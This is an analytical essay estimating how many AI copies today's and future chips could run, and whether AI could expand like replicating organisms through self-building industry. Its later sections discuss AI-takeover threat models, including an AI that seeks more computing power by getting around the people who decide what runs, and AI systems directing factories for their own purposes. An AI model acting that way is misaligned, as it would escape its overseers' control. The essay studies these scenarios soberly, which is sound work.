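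All estimates of how many AIs could run at once divide the available computing capacity by the capacity each AI uses, measured in FLOP/s or tokens per second. They differ in the hardware they include, which may be one training cluster, one company's servers or all the AI chips in the world. They differ even more in what they count as one AI, which can be an instance writing at a chosen speed, a system that does as much computing as a brain, or a human-equivalent worker, meaning the output that matches one person's working day. Somebody with access to the servers could count the instances, but a human-equivalent worker is a unit of output, so one fast instance may amount to several workers.

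### Running copies on the training hardware

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 that the chips OpenAI had used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it. OpenAI has not published the details, so he assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He estimated that the model had about 500 billion weights. At two FLOP per weight, generating a token takes 10¹² FLOP, so the chips could generate 3 million tokens a second. Davidson allowed each copy 10 tokens a second, a generous figure for everything one person writes, says and thinks.

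The number of weights actually cancels out of this calculation. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, while running the model takes two. If a company trains a model with N weights on D tokens in T seconds, the same chips can then write

(6 × N × D / T) / (2 × N) = 3 × D / T

tokens per second. Davidson's figures imply about 10 trillion training tokens, and three times that over 115 days is 3 million a second. He also supposed that GPT-5 would have ten times the weights and ten times the training text, and that GPT-6 would multiply both by ten again. This gave him 3 million copies and then 30 million, but only the additional text raised the number.

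The method assumes that chips do as much arithmetic per second when running a model as when training it. In practice they do less when running it, because memory limits decoding. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips reach 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed in inference. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes 40 percent for training. On those figures, Davidson's count is too high by a factor of 1.3 to 8.

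In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to a future system, arguing that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training took 10³⁰ FLOP and each copy needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that much computation would run about 300 million copies for a year. This training run would be more than 30,000 times as large as the one Davidson assumed for GPT-4, which explains most of the difference between the two estimates.

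Any such forecast depends on how the compute needed to run a model changes as training runs grow. For example, suppose a company trains the first human-level AI in 2030, using 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days. Its chips can then perform about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. The table starts from Davidson's figures for GPT-4 and assumes each copy runs at 10 tokens a second, except in the row based on the brain.

| Assumption about running costs | FLOP/s per copy | Copies |
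|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token grows in proportion to training compute | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ | 350,000 |
| Each copy needs as much computing as a human brain | 10¹⁵ | 23 million |
| FLOP per token grows with the square root of training compute | 8.2 × 10¹⁴ | 28 million |
| FLOP per token stays the same as GPT-4's | 10¹³ | 2.3 billion |

The first assumption is the least plausible. It would mean that the company made the model thousands of times larger without training it on any more text. Developers who want the best model for their budget usually increase the number of weights and the amount of text together, so each grows with the square root of the budget. The last row assumes that efficiency gains offset all growth in the model's size. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed something close to this in 2024, because GPT-4 by then cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release.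 He suggested that AI companies might soon run 100 million human-equivalents.

Published estimates of how many copies of the first human-level AI could run at once mostly fall between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions. The low estimates usually come from assuming that the AI needs many more tokens than a person to do the same work. If it needs a thousand times as many, 28 million copies do the work of 28,000 people.

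Davidson's use of the training cluster is also questionable, because it gives at best the number of copies that one company could start on the first day. A company whose AI could do any remote job would earn enough to outbid most other users of chips, so the number of copies would soon depend on the world's stock of chips. If several companies had such an AI, the chips would still end up running human-level AI, whichever company won the bidding.

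### Comparing chips with brains

Joseph Carlsmith concluded in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI used for inference in 2025 performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the equivalent of about 100,000 human brains.

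Epoch AI describes this result as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million. That must be a mistake, since 7 million is about 70 times 100,000. The true gap is even smaller, because the chips run all day and the 7 million are people who work eight hours a day. OpenAI's 116,000 brains (the unrounded figure) would do the work of about 350,000 such people, a twentieth of 7 million.

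Carlsmith's figure is very uncertain. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per brain, the same chips would match more than a million brains. The bigger problem is that the brain's computing power doesn't determine how much a language model needs. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 uses between 100 and 600 billion FLOP per token, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough for 1,700 to 10,000 tokens a second, far faster than any person thinks in words. The brain comparison is therefore a poor way to count existing systems, though it may be a reasonable guess for some future system that computes as much as a person does.

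### Comparing tokens with a day's work

In its preferred method, Epoch AI first estimates how many tokens OpenAI's models write in a day. It does this in two ways. In the first, it assumes OpenAI has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and uses 44 percent of them for inference. The inference chips perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens. In the second, it assumes that ChatGPT sends 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each including reasoning, and that other companies' programs using OpenAI's models add 25 percent more tokens. This gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 19 trillion.

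As a check, Epoch AI points out that Google's models were processing 980 trillion tokens a month, or more than 30 trillion a day. That total probably includes input tokens, which weakens the check. If the models processed eight input tokens for every output token, they produced under 4 trillion output tokens a day.

Epoch AI converts tokens into workers using the speed at which people think in words, about 380 words a minute, because counting only the words they write or speak would leave out most of their thinking. Over eight hours this comes to about 240,000 tokens per person. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

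GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person for the same work. According to METR, a research organization that tests AI systems on software tasks, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A person thinking in words would get through about 30,000 tokens in that time. At METR's rates, an eight-hour day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens are equivalent to a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

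Epoch AI combines the two conversions into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The conversion based on METR's tasks deserves more weight because it compares finished work instead of counting words. But it covers only software tasks that the model can complete, which leaves out work like translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill. OpenAI also couldn't have replaced 7 million employees in 2025, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do with any number of tokens.

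An estimate of 7 million AI instances is far larger than the number of AI researchers, though tiny compared with the world's workforce. The leading AI companies together employ roughly 10,000 people, and the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

Another way to convert hardware into labour is through prices. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed equates about $80 of model use at 2025 prices with 13 hours of a software engineer's work, or about $6 an hour. Amazon charged twice that to rent an H100 for an hour, so an H100 could do two hours of expert work every hour. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024 could then do 8 million hours' worth every hour. The world has about a billion knowledge workers, so caseymilkweed concludes that AI could replace less than 1 percent of them, even if it could do all their tasks.

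This understates the result, because chips run 168 hours a week and people work about 40. Eight million hours of work every hour, day and night, would match about 34 million full-time workers, or 3.4 percent. The result depends just as much on the rental price. If an H100 cost $2 an hour instead of $12, then $6 would pay for three hours of chip time, and the total would fall to about 5.6 million workers. Converting through prices also includes the profit margins of the model's developer and the cloud company, which don't affect how much work a chip can do.

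*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post, estimates that the world's chips could run 6.8 million full-time agents in early 2026. It assumes that 3.6 million H200 chips are used for inference, in eight-chip servers that each average 1,500 tokens a second, and that each agent needs 100 tokens a second. Two other calculations in the post, offered as support, give about 8 million agents based on AI companies' revenue and 15 million based on electricity. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because revenue shows how many tokens customers bought, not how many the chips could have produced. The post also assumes a world stock of only 6 million H200s, equivalent to less than a third of the computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

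### More copies or faster ones

In April 2025, Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Running day and night, those copies would do as much thinking as 150 million people working eight-hour days.

The detailed table in the same forecast has lower numbers for the last quarter of 2027, with 600,000 copies each running at 430 tokens a second. Dean takes human speed to be 10 words a second, so 430 tokens a second is about 32 times human speed. The table implies a total of about 260 million tokens a second, compared with about 670 million for a million copies at 50 times human speed.

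Dean also shows how far a company can trade number of instances for speed. He considers a model of 10 trillion weights, which takes up 5 terabytes at four bits each, on a thousand specialized chips. If every chip holds the whole model and fills its spare memory with KV caches, each chip can run 440 instances, for a total of 440,000, each writing 45 tokens a second. If the company instead spreads each copy of the model over ten chips and runs only ten instances on it, the chips run 1,000 instances in total, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. This faster arrangement produces about a fifteenth as many tokens overall because its batches are so small.

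A company might still choose to run fewer, faster instances because some work has to be done in order. If every step of a proof depends on the last, for example, a thousand fast instances can finish it sooner than 440,000 slow ones. An estimate of how many copies could run is therefore incomplete without their speed.

The supply of chips has roughly matched Dean's forecast so far. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2025, and chip makers had sold about 20 million. But his estimate of the number of copies also depends on the specialized chip, which did not exist when he wrote and which he projects will have 200 times the memory speed of an H100. He also assumes that AI will speed up research so much that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable.

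### What the Blackwell chips could run

A more recent estimate can start from Epoch AI's figures for how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate with Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025. The chips would fill about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. They could generate between 150,000 and 7 million tokens per month for each person on Earth, depending on input length.

An instance that runs nonstop at 35 tokens a second writes about 3 million tokens a day. That is the work of 12 or 13 people by the thinking-speed conversion, or between 0.4 and 4 people by the conversion from METR's tasks. The table applies both conversions to the whole capacity.

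| Input tokens | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens/s | Workers, at 8 million tokens a day | Workers, at 800,000 | Workers, at 240,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 220 million | 2.2 billion | 7.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 65 million | 650 million | 2.2 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 5.4 million | 54 million | 180 million |

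The number of instances varies 40-fold with input length, and the number of workers varies more than 1,300-fold. The largest figure, 7.2 billion, is close to the world's population. It requires short inputs and assumes that every token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which is inconsistent with METR's task results. Software agents usually work with long inputs, so METR's rates best match the rows for 25,000 and 128,000 tokens, which give 5 million to 650 million workers. METR measured GPT-5, not Kimi K2.6, but the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

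Some corrections would raise these estimates and others would lower them. Blackwell chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, so all chips together could run up to 2.5 times as many instances. If capacity has kept growing 3.4-fold a year, it was also about 2.5 times as large by the end of September 2026. But the best public test results in spring 2026 reached only a quarter of the calculated output for 8,000-token inputs. AI companies also use much of their hardware for research and training, which the table doesn't account for.

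Agents don't write continuously. In a study of AI research tasks that caseymilkweed quotes, agents wrote about 499,000 tokens in an eight-hour run, an average of 17 a second. They read 29 million tokens in the same time, 58 for every one they wrote. If waiting agents count too, the limit is the memory for their KV caches. With 128,000-token inputs, the racks could hold the caches of about 170 million instances at once, although only 14 million could write at 35 tokens a second. Whether the other 156 million count as "running" depends on the definition, since any of them could resume but they couldn't all do so at the same time.

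### Why long reasoning lowers the count

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Each token takes about as much computing as before, but a task takes more tokens, so the same chips can complete fewer tasks. If an hour of human work took 10 million tokens instead of 1 million, the 65 million workers in the middle row of the table would become 6.5 million. Long reasoning also lengthens the context, which reduces how many instances a rack can run at a given speed.

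*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* argues that the first AI to match top human experts may be expensive to run, so few copies could run at once. If a model can solve harder problems by reasoning for longer, a company may reach expert level sooner by having a weaker model reason at great length. According to the paper, earlier estimates of tens or hundreds of millions of copies were based on the assumption that the first expert-level AI would be cheap to run.

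The essay's example starts from OpenAI's spending on computing, which was then about $5 billion a year, or $570,000 an hour. Tripling every year for three years, this becomes about $15 million an hour. Suppose that a top expert costs $300 an hour and that the AI costs ten times as much for the same work. Since the AI can work about four hours for every hour that a person works, the company gets

$15 million / ($300 × 10) × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents.

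OpenAI's planned spending of about $50 billion for 2026 is close to this path. The factor of ten is only an assumption, and the cost was far lower for tasks that models could already do in 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 did an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, while the engineer might earn $50 to $100. If the AI cost a tenth as much as the human instead of ten times as much, the formula would give 2 million. The assumption is more reasonable for the hardest tasks a model can manage, which are the ones the essay is about.

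A company could also split its chips between a few instances that reason at length about the hardest problems and many more that answer quickly. So 20,000 is the number of top experts it could replace if it used all its chips for that, and it might prefer a larger number of less able workers.

The shortage may not last. The essay suggests that efficiency gains could increase the number 50-fold in a year, which would take 20,000 to a million. In a reply to a reader, its author says the phase with only a few such AIs might last three months or less. But at 50-fold a year, 20,000 would grow only to about 53,000 in three months, so a phase that short would require much faster progress.

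### How many are running now

Nobody publishes a worldwide count of AI instances, but the number of tokens processed gives a rough idea. Exponential View estimates that number at 5 billion a second, and the estimate of instances depends on how many of those tokens are output.

| Input tokens per output token | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens/s | Share of the Blackwell chips' calculated capacity |
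|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 560 million | 16 million | 3% |
| 25 | 190 million | 5.5 million | 3% |
| 128 | 39 million | 1.1 million | 8% |

If instances wrote at 35 tokens a second, between 1 and 16 million of them were writing at an average moment in early 2026. This averages over day and night, so the number at busy times must be higher.

The world used only 3 to 8 percent of the calculated capacity of these chips, even though companies were complaining of a shortage. The calculated capacity is probably far more than companies could have sold. Real test runs reached a quarter of it, the largest closed models may need four times as much chip time per token as Kimi K2.6, and perhaps half of the chips were doing research and training. Together, those three factors would reduce the capacity 32-fold, to about 3 percent. The match with actual use should not be taken literally, because older chips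 also served many of the tokens and small models produced many of them using less chip time. Still, the calculation suggests that a commercial service with that hardware could not run the 570 million instances in the earlier table.

In a smaller example, Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens per day. At the rates from METR's tasks, that is equivalent to between an eighth of a worker and one and a quarter workers per employee, or 11,000 to 106,000 workers across the company. This is an upper limit on the useful work, because it assumes employees used the tokens as productively as a successful run on a METR task.

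In September 2026, CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported Anthropic's published count of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the company's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If these agents made all of those decisions, each averaged at least one every 80 seconds.

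If Claude took the same computing power to run as Kimi K2.6, 30,000 agents with 128,000-token inputs would fill about 100 GB200 racks, less than 2 percent of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Claude probably takes more, but even at ten times as much, the agents would have needed only about a sixth of Anthropic's computing power. The 30,000 agents don't include instances that were working for Anthropic's customers.

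## Arguments that the comparison overstates or understates AI expansion

Some writers think that treating AI as a replicator makes it look more independent than it is, because no AI model can supply its own resources. Others think that comparing AI to bacteria leaves out ways AI can expand that bacteria can't. The arguments variously concern the number of instances, the work those instances do, or control of the chips, power and factories they need.

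### Dependence on people

Blair Fix, who writes about economics and evolution, argued in 2023 that fears of an AI takeover misunderstand what makes an organism successful. Evolution rewards competence at surviving and reproducing, and most of that competence involves no understanding. A virus, for example, takes over a cell without knowing any genetics. Fix uses breakfast to show what an AI lacks. A person needs a supply chain to deliver the food and a metabolism to use it, and an AI model has neither of its own. People design its equipment, supply its electricity and repair what breaks, and Fix thinks ChatGPT would last a few seconds at best if they stopped. He doubts that anything except evolution could produce a machine that sustains and reproduces itself, and concludes that an AI released into the wild would go extinct.

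The technology investor Elad Gil also considers AI's physical dependence decisive, but he expects it to end. He distinguishes AI as a technology, which can do great harm, from AI as a species that competes with humans for resources. While AI is only a technology, people can shut down every data center if they have to. Gil thinks at most two breakthroughs would turn it into a species: AI that writes its own successors, and robots advanced enough to build their own factories. Versions that took more computing power and energy would then leave more copies, as organisms that take more resources leave more offspring.

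Fix is right that AI depends on people, but this limits its growth only while people choose not to build, and they are now building fast. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, and because the chips were also more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. Livestock also depend on people, yet they outweigh humanity in the biomass estimates by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, because people gain from feeding them.

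Fix's argument is much stronger when it concerns control of resources. A model that nobody wanted to run could not keep its chips powered or replace them when they failed. Stopping a model that many companies profited from would be harder, because each would have to give up that income.

AI meets Gil's first condition only in part. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. But people still decide which models to train and run, so a model that sought more computing power would gain nothing unless it pleased those people or got around them. AI is further from meeting the second condition. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which could do little useful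 work. AI therefore remains a technology in Gil's sense, though a technology can still spread quickly.

### Starting on hardware that already exists

One *E. coli* cell needs about 23 doublings to become 10 million cells, which takes nearly eight hours at full speed. A new AI model can skip this gradual doubling because its hardware already exists when training ends. The number of instances can go from none to millions as fast as machines load the weights.

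Suppose a company wants to run 10 million instances of Kimi K2.6. A GB200 rack can run about 11,400 instances at the output Epoch AI calculated for 8,000-token inputs, so the company needs about 880 racks. If one rack starts with the weights and the number of loaded racks doubles every 400 seconds, as it would over a 10-gigabit link, loading all 880 takes about 67 minutes. If each rack runs only 2,800 instances, as in SemiAnalysis's April test, the company needs about 3,600 racks, and loading them takes 80 minutes. Links inside a data center are usually much faster, so loading could take less time.

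The 880 racks cost about $3.4 billion, including networking and storage, and draw about 119 megawatts. Chip factories and construction crews did the slow work of building this capacity before the model was ready.

The argument assumes that the chips are idle, but most are already in use. Demand for tokens already seems to be growing faster than hardware capacity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Most instances of a new model would therefore replace instances of older ones. Similarly, if every cell in a full flask exchanged its genome for a new one overnight, the new strain would go from zero to millions of cells, but the flask would hold no more cells than before. If the new model needed more memory or chip time than the old one, the total number of instances would fall.

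The chips that trained the model are an exception, at least until the company needs them for its next training run.

The jump is therefore much more in the number of instances of one model than in the total number of AI instances. It can still change what work AI instances do. If a new model can do a job that no earlier model could, millions of instances can start on it within hours, whereas a country that needs millions more engineers has to educate them. But those instances all have the same weights, so if one cannot solve a problem, the others may fail too.

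### More instances from the same chips

AI developers seem able to cut the computing a task requires by about two thirds within a year, while a bacterium can't do the same with the material in each of its offspring. If hardware capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and better software triples what the same chips can do each year at a fixed level of ability, the number of instances at that level can grow 10.2-fold a year. The number would double about every 3.6 months, compared with every 6.8 months from hardware growth alone.

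The figure of three comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and their largest sample covers 93 models tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They estimated that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best performance for the money.

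Part of this fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between providers rather than from more instances per chip. Gundlach and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with only open models. Anyone can run these models, so providers have little room to charge more than the cost of the chips. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found a remaining fall of about a factor of three a year.

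That factor is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the GPQA Diamond result of 3.22 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Combined with the growth in hardware, the interval implies a doubling time of 2.7 to 5 months. According to the paper, the estimate also relies on only two tests and a small number of open models over a short period.

How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the level of ability. The price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest.

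Prices per token can exaggerate the gains because they leave out how many tokens a model uses, and reasoning models use many more per task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than 10-fold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. Earlier work cited by Gundlach and colleagues put the fall at between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate is lower, partly because they counted the tokens each model used.

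More recent evidence on the cost per task is inconclusive. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplied each model's listed price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. After adjusting for quality, the paper could not determine whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen since April 2025. Its data covered only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best value over the period, and two thirds of the observations relied on token counts measured later. The result doesn't show that costs have stopped falling, but the earlier rate of decline may not have continued.

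Other evidence suggests that cheap models are still catching up quickly. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), budget models now match the leading models of one quarter earlier on most tests of agents and professional work. The price of an input token also fell about 60-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, according to the same paper. That means the price only halved about once a year, but Luna is far more capable than GPT-3, so the price of GPT-3's level of ability must have fallen faster.

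The doubling time of 3.6 months applies only to a fixed level of ability, and many users want the best model available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. If cost tracks chip time, a 3.4-fold growth in hardware would allow 13 percent more of these runs each year with a 3-fold rise in cost, and 81 percent fewer with an 18-fold rise. The number of runs would be slightly lower in both cases, because each dollar also buys more chip time every year.

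The number of AI instances that can do what last year's models could may therefore double every few months while the number of instances of the best models shrinks. Developers can use efficiency gains to run more instances or to run a larger model with longer reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast at a fixed cost per run as they did when spending per run could rise.

### Training and running AI together

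A company that doubles its computing power can run twice as many instances. Epoch AI argues that the company can also use the extra chips to train a better model, which will do more with each unit of computing, so the company's output will more than double. A bacterial culture given twice as much sugar grows twice as many cells, but the new cells are no more productive than the old ones.

Epoch AI derives the size of this effect from two assumptions. Let T be the compute used for training, I the compute used for inference, and f(T, I) the output, which could be lines of working code or research results. The first assumption is that output is proportional to I, so twice as many instances of the same model do twice as much work. The second is that a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. If training compute falls by a factor of x, the developer can keep output the same by raising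 inference compute by a factor of x^c:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

Developers already trade the cost of training a model against the cost of running it. They can train a small model on far more text than its size would normally justify, or on the outputs of a larger model, which raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of each answer. They can also spend less on training and more on each answer by having the model try each problem many times and keeping the best result.

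Setting x equal to T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, output is then proportional to

I × T^c.

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If so, a company that doubles its training and inference compute from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each gets four times the output. If c were 0.5, it would get 2.8 times the output. In either case, compute for running instances only doubles, so most of the argument concerns how much work the instances do.

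The trade between training and inference compute works only over a limited range, usually a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI replies that increasing returns don't require an unlimited trade, since a company can increase both together and keep the ratio within bounds. But the effect must end at some point. A model can't produce an original token with less than about one FLOP, for example, and for many tasks more training will stop helping long before that.

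Epoch AI also sets aside the effect on prices. If AI companies produce four times as much code, customers may pay less for each line, so the value of the output would rise less than fourfold. The first assumption can also fail for work that has to be done in order.

This argument also overlaps with the previous one. Gundlach and colleagues include better training data and the training of small models on the outputs of large ones in their definition of software progress. Part of the threefold annual gain may therefore come from extra training compute, so multiplying it by the full benefit of increasing returns would count some of the same improvement twice.

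Increasing returns have their most dramatic effect if the output is more chips. Epoch AI describes a toy economy whose only equipment is a stock of K chips. A fraction q of them trains models, and the rest runs models that make chips:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K.

More chips lead to more training, which makes every chip better at producing chips. Epoch AI uses c = 1, q = ½ and starting values of 1 for both K and T, which gives the exact solution K = (T² + 1)/2 and T = tan(t/4 + π/4). The chip stock, K, first doubles after 1.05 units of time, and the next three doublings take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30. By contrast, bacteria in fresh broth take the same time for each doubling.

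In the toy economy, the stock of chips becomes infinite when t reaches π, so the model must stop being accurate before then. The model leaves out factories, power plants and land, and its chips never wear out. It also assumes that AI can manufacture chips, and the estimates of how fast that could happen come from studies of real industries.

### An industry that builds itself

An AI model's weights don't build the machine they run on, but a whole industry might build such machines if AI and robots did all the work. No single robot would need to copy itself. Mines, power plants, chip factories and robot factories would together produce more mines, power plants and factories, much as the three units of von Neumann's machine reproduce only as a group.

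Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has calculated how fast this could happen. He used input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining, and the entry for aircraft manufacturing includes aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder took the 2017 tables for the United States, which cover 402 industries, and assumed that robots and computers replaced human workers. He then calculated the maximum rate at which the system could expand by reinvesting what it produced, which von Neumann had shown how to compute.

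As a result, physical output would double about once a year. Binder assumes no new technology except AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, which he says current systems are not close to doing. Today's economy can't grow this fast because new factories would have no workers. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Manufactured workers would remove that limit. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

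Annual doubling is slower than the current growth of AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. AI hardware can outgrow the rest of the economy because it draws money, workers and materials from other industries and because each generation of chips is better. It can't do so forever, and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic changes in the economy. A self-expanding industry would be such a change. At first, it would probably let the number of AI instances keep growing at the present rate for longer, since on Binder's figures it would not make that growth faster.

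Some researchers expect much faster doubling eventually. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. In their account, AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines replicate themselves, and finally factories build products with atomic precision.

| Source | What doubles | Conditions | Doubling time |
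|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Physical output | Full automation | About 1 year |
| Binder | Physical output | Full automation, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Binder | Physical output | Full automation, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder | Electricity generation | Starting from today's economy | About 4 years, then 2 |
| Denain and Rivière | Annual production of four-legged robots | A surge in demand, with people running the factories | 5 to 8 months |
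| Denain and Rivière | Annual production of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots | A surge in demand, with people running the factories | 10 to 16 months |
| Forethought | The physical economy | A possibility under discussion | 1 week |

Even a one-week doubling time would be about 500 times as long as *E. coli*'s 20 minutes. A one-year doubling time is about 26,000 times as long.

Fast-breeding organisms show that rapid physical replication is possible. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on automated industry, treats their growth as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. A reader objected that their growth should be a lower bound, because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design.

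Neither bound is well supported. Bacteria show that it is physically possible for a complex object to copy itself in minutes, but they do it by assembling molecules from dissolved nutrients. A robot contains machined metal, motors and chips, each made in a factory with its own suppliers. Microbes would be a better guide to machines that could build themselves from equally simple inputs, but such machines are closer to the last of Forethought's phases than to any present factory. Even microbes can take years to double where energy is scarce.

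### Construction times, parts and chips

Denain and Rivière studied a scenario in which robots suddenly become useful and people try to build as many as possible. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Companies could convert an existing American car plant in six to ten months.

A simple calculation shows how much such delays matter. Suppose that an industry would double every year if its new factories could start work at once, but that each takes L years to build. With full reinvestment and no wear, its growth rate r satisfies

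r × e^(rL) = ln 2.

The doubling time rises from 12 months to about 17 if construction takes nine months, and to 24 if it takes two years. Gigawatt data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Construction delays slow growth without stopping it, because an expanding industry keeps starting new factories while earlier ones are still being built.

Scarce parts can temporarily lower the limit on expansion. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, gear mechanisms that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. If all the suitable reducers made today went into humanoids, they would supply about 500,000 robots a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that if demand begins to surge at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later. They consider 5 to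 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

Industrial growth during earlier emergencies is another point of comparison. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country's wartime mobilization and 2.8-fold a year during it. Building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with huge government funding. Robots good enough to replace most manual workers could attract more money than any of these programmes did, but a wartime government could also order entire industries to change what they made.

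Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of suitable AI arriving. This is higher than Denain and Rivière's range for humanoids, but he includes machines of many shapes, such as mechanical arms and self-driving excavators. Denain and Rivière also left out the possibility of robots helping to build more robots, which would matter most after the first few waves of production. The two estimates therefore disagree less than they appear to. However, Binder's tables would not reveal a shortage of one particular part, such as a gear.

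Advanced chips are harder to make than gears because they require precision measured in nanometres, while manufacturers can make reducers to tolerances of micrometres without a clean room. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that customers were still asking for more. Binder calculates that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would barely affect the growth rate, because they make up a small part of total output. But this calculation is about cost, and if chip makers couldn't expand at all for several years, a higher price would not produce the missing chips.

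Raw materials seem less likely to stop the expansion. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive ores would do little to slow the economy. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown several times over. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to closer to two years than one.

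Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This assumes that those workers could learn the remaining task and were willing to do it.

An industry of this kind would answer Fix's objection that AI has no supply chain of its own. It would also weaken his argument that companies which replaced workers everywhere would destroy their customers' incomes and then have no reason to invest. Binder's automated economy uses much of its output to expand itself, so its growth depends far less on what workers can afford.

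However, somebody would still own the machines. Binder discusses companies and governments that control them, and he worries that rulers who no longer needed taxpayers or soldiers could ignore their citizens. For AI to become a competing species in Gil's sense, AI systems would have to direct the factories for their own purposes. Input-output tables can help estimate how fast those factories might multiply, but they contain no evidence about who would control them.
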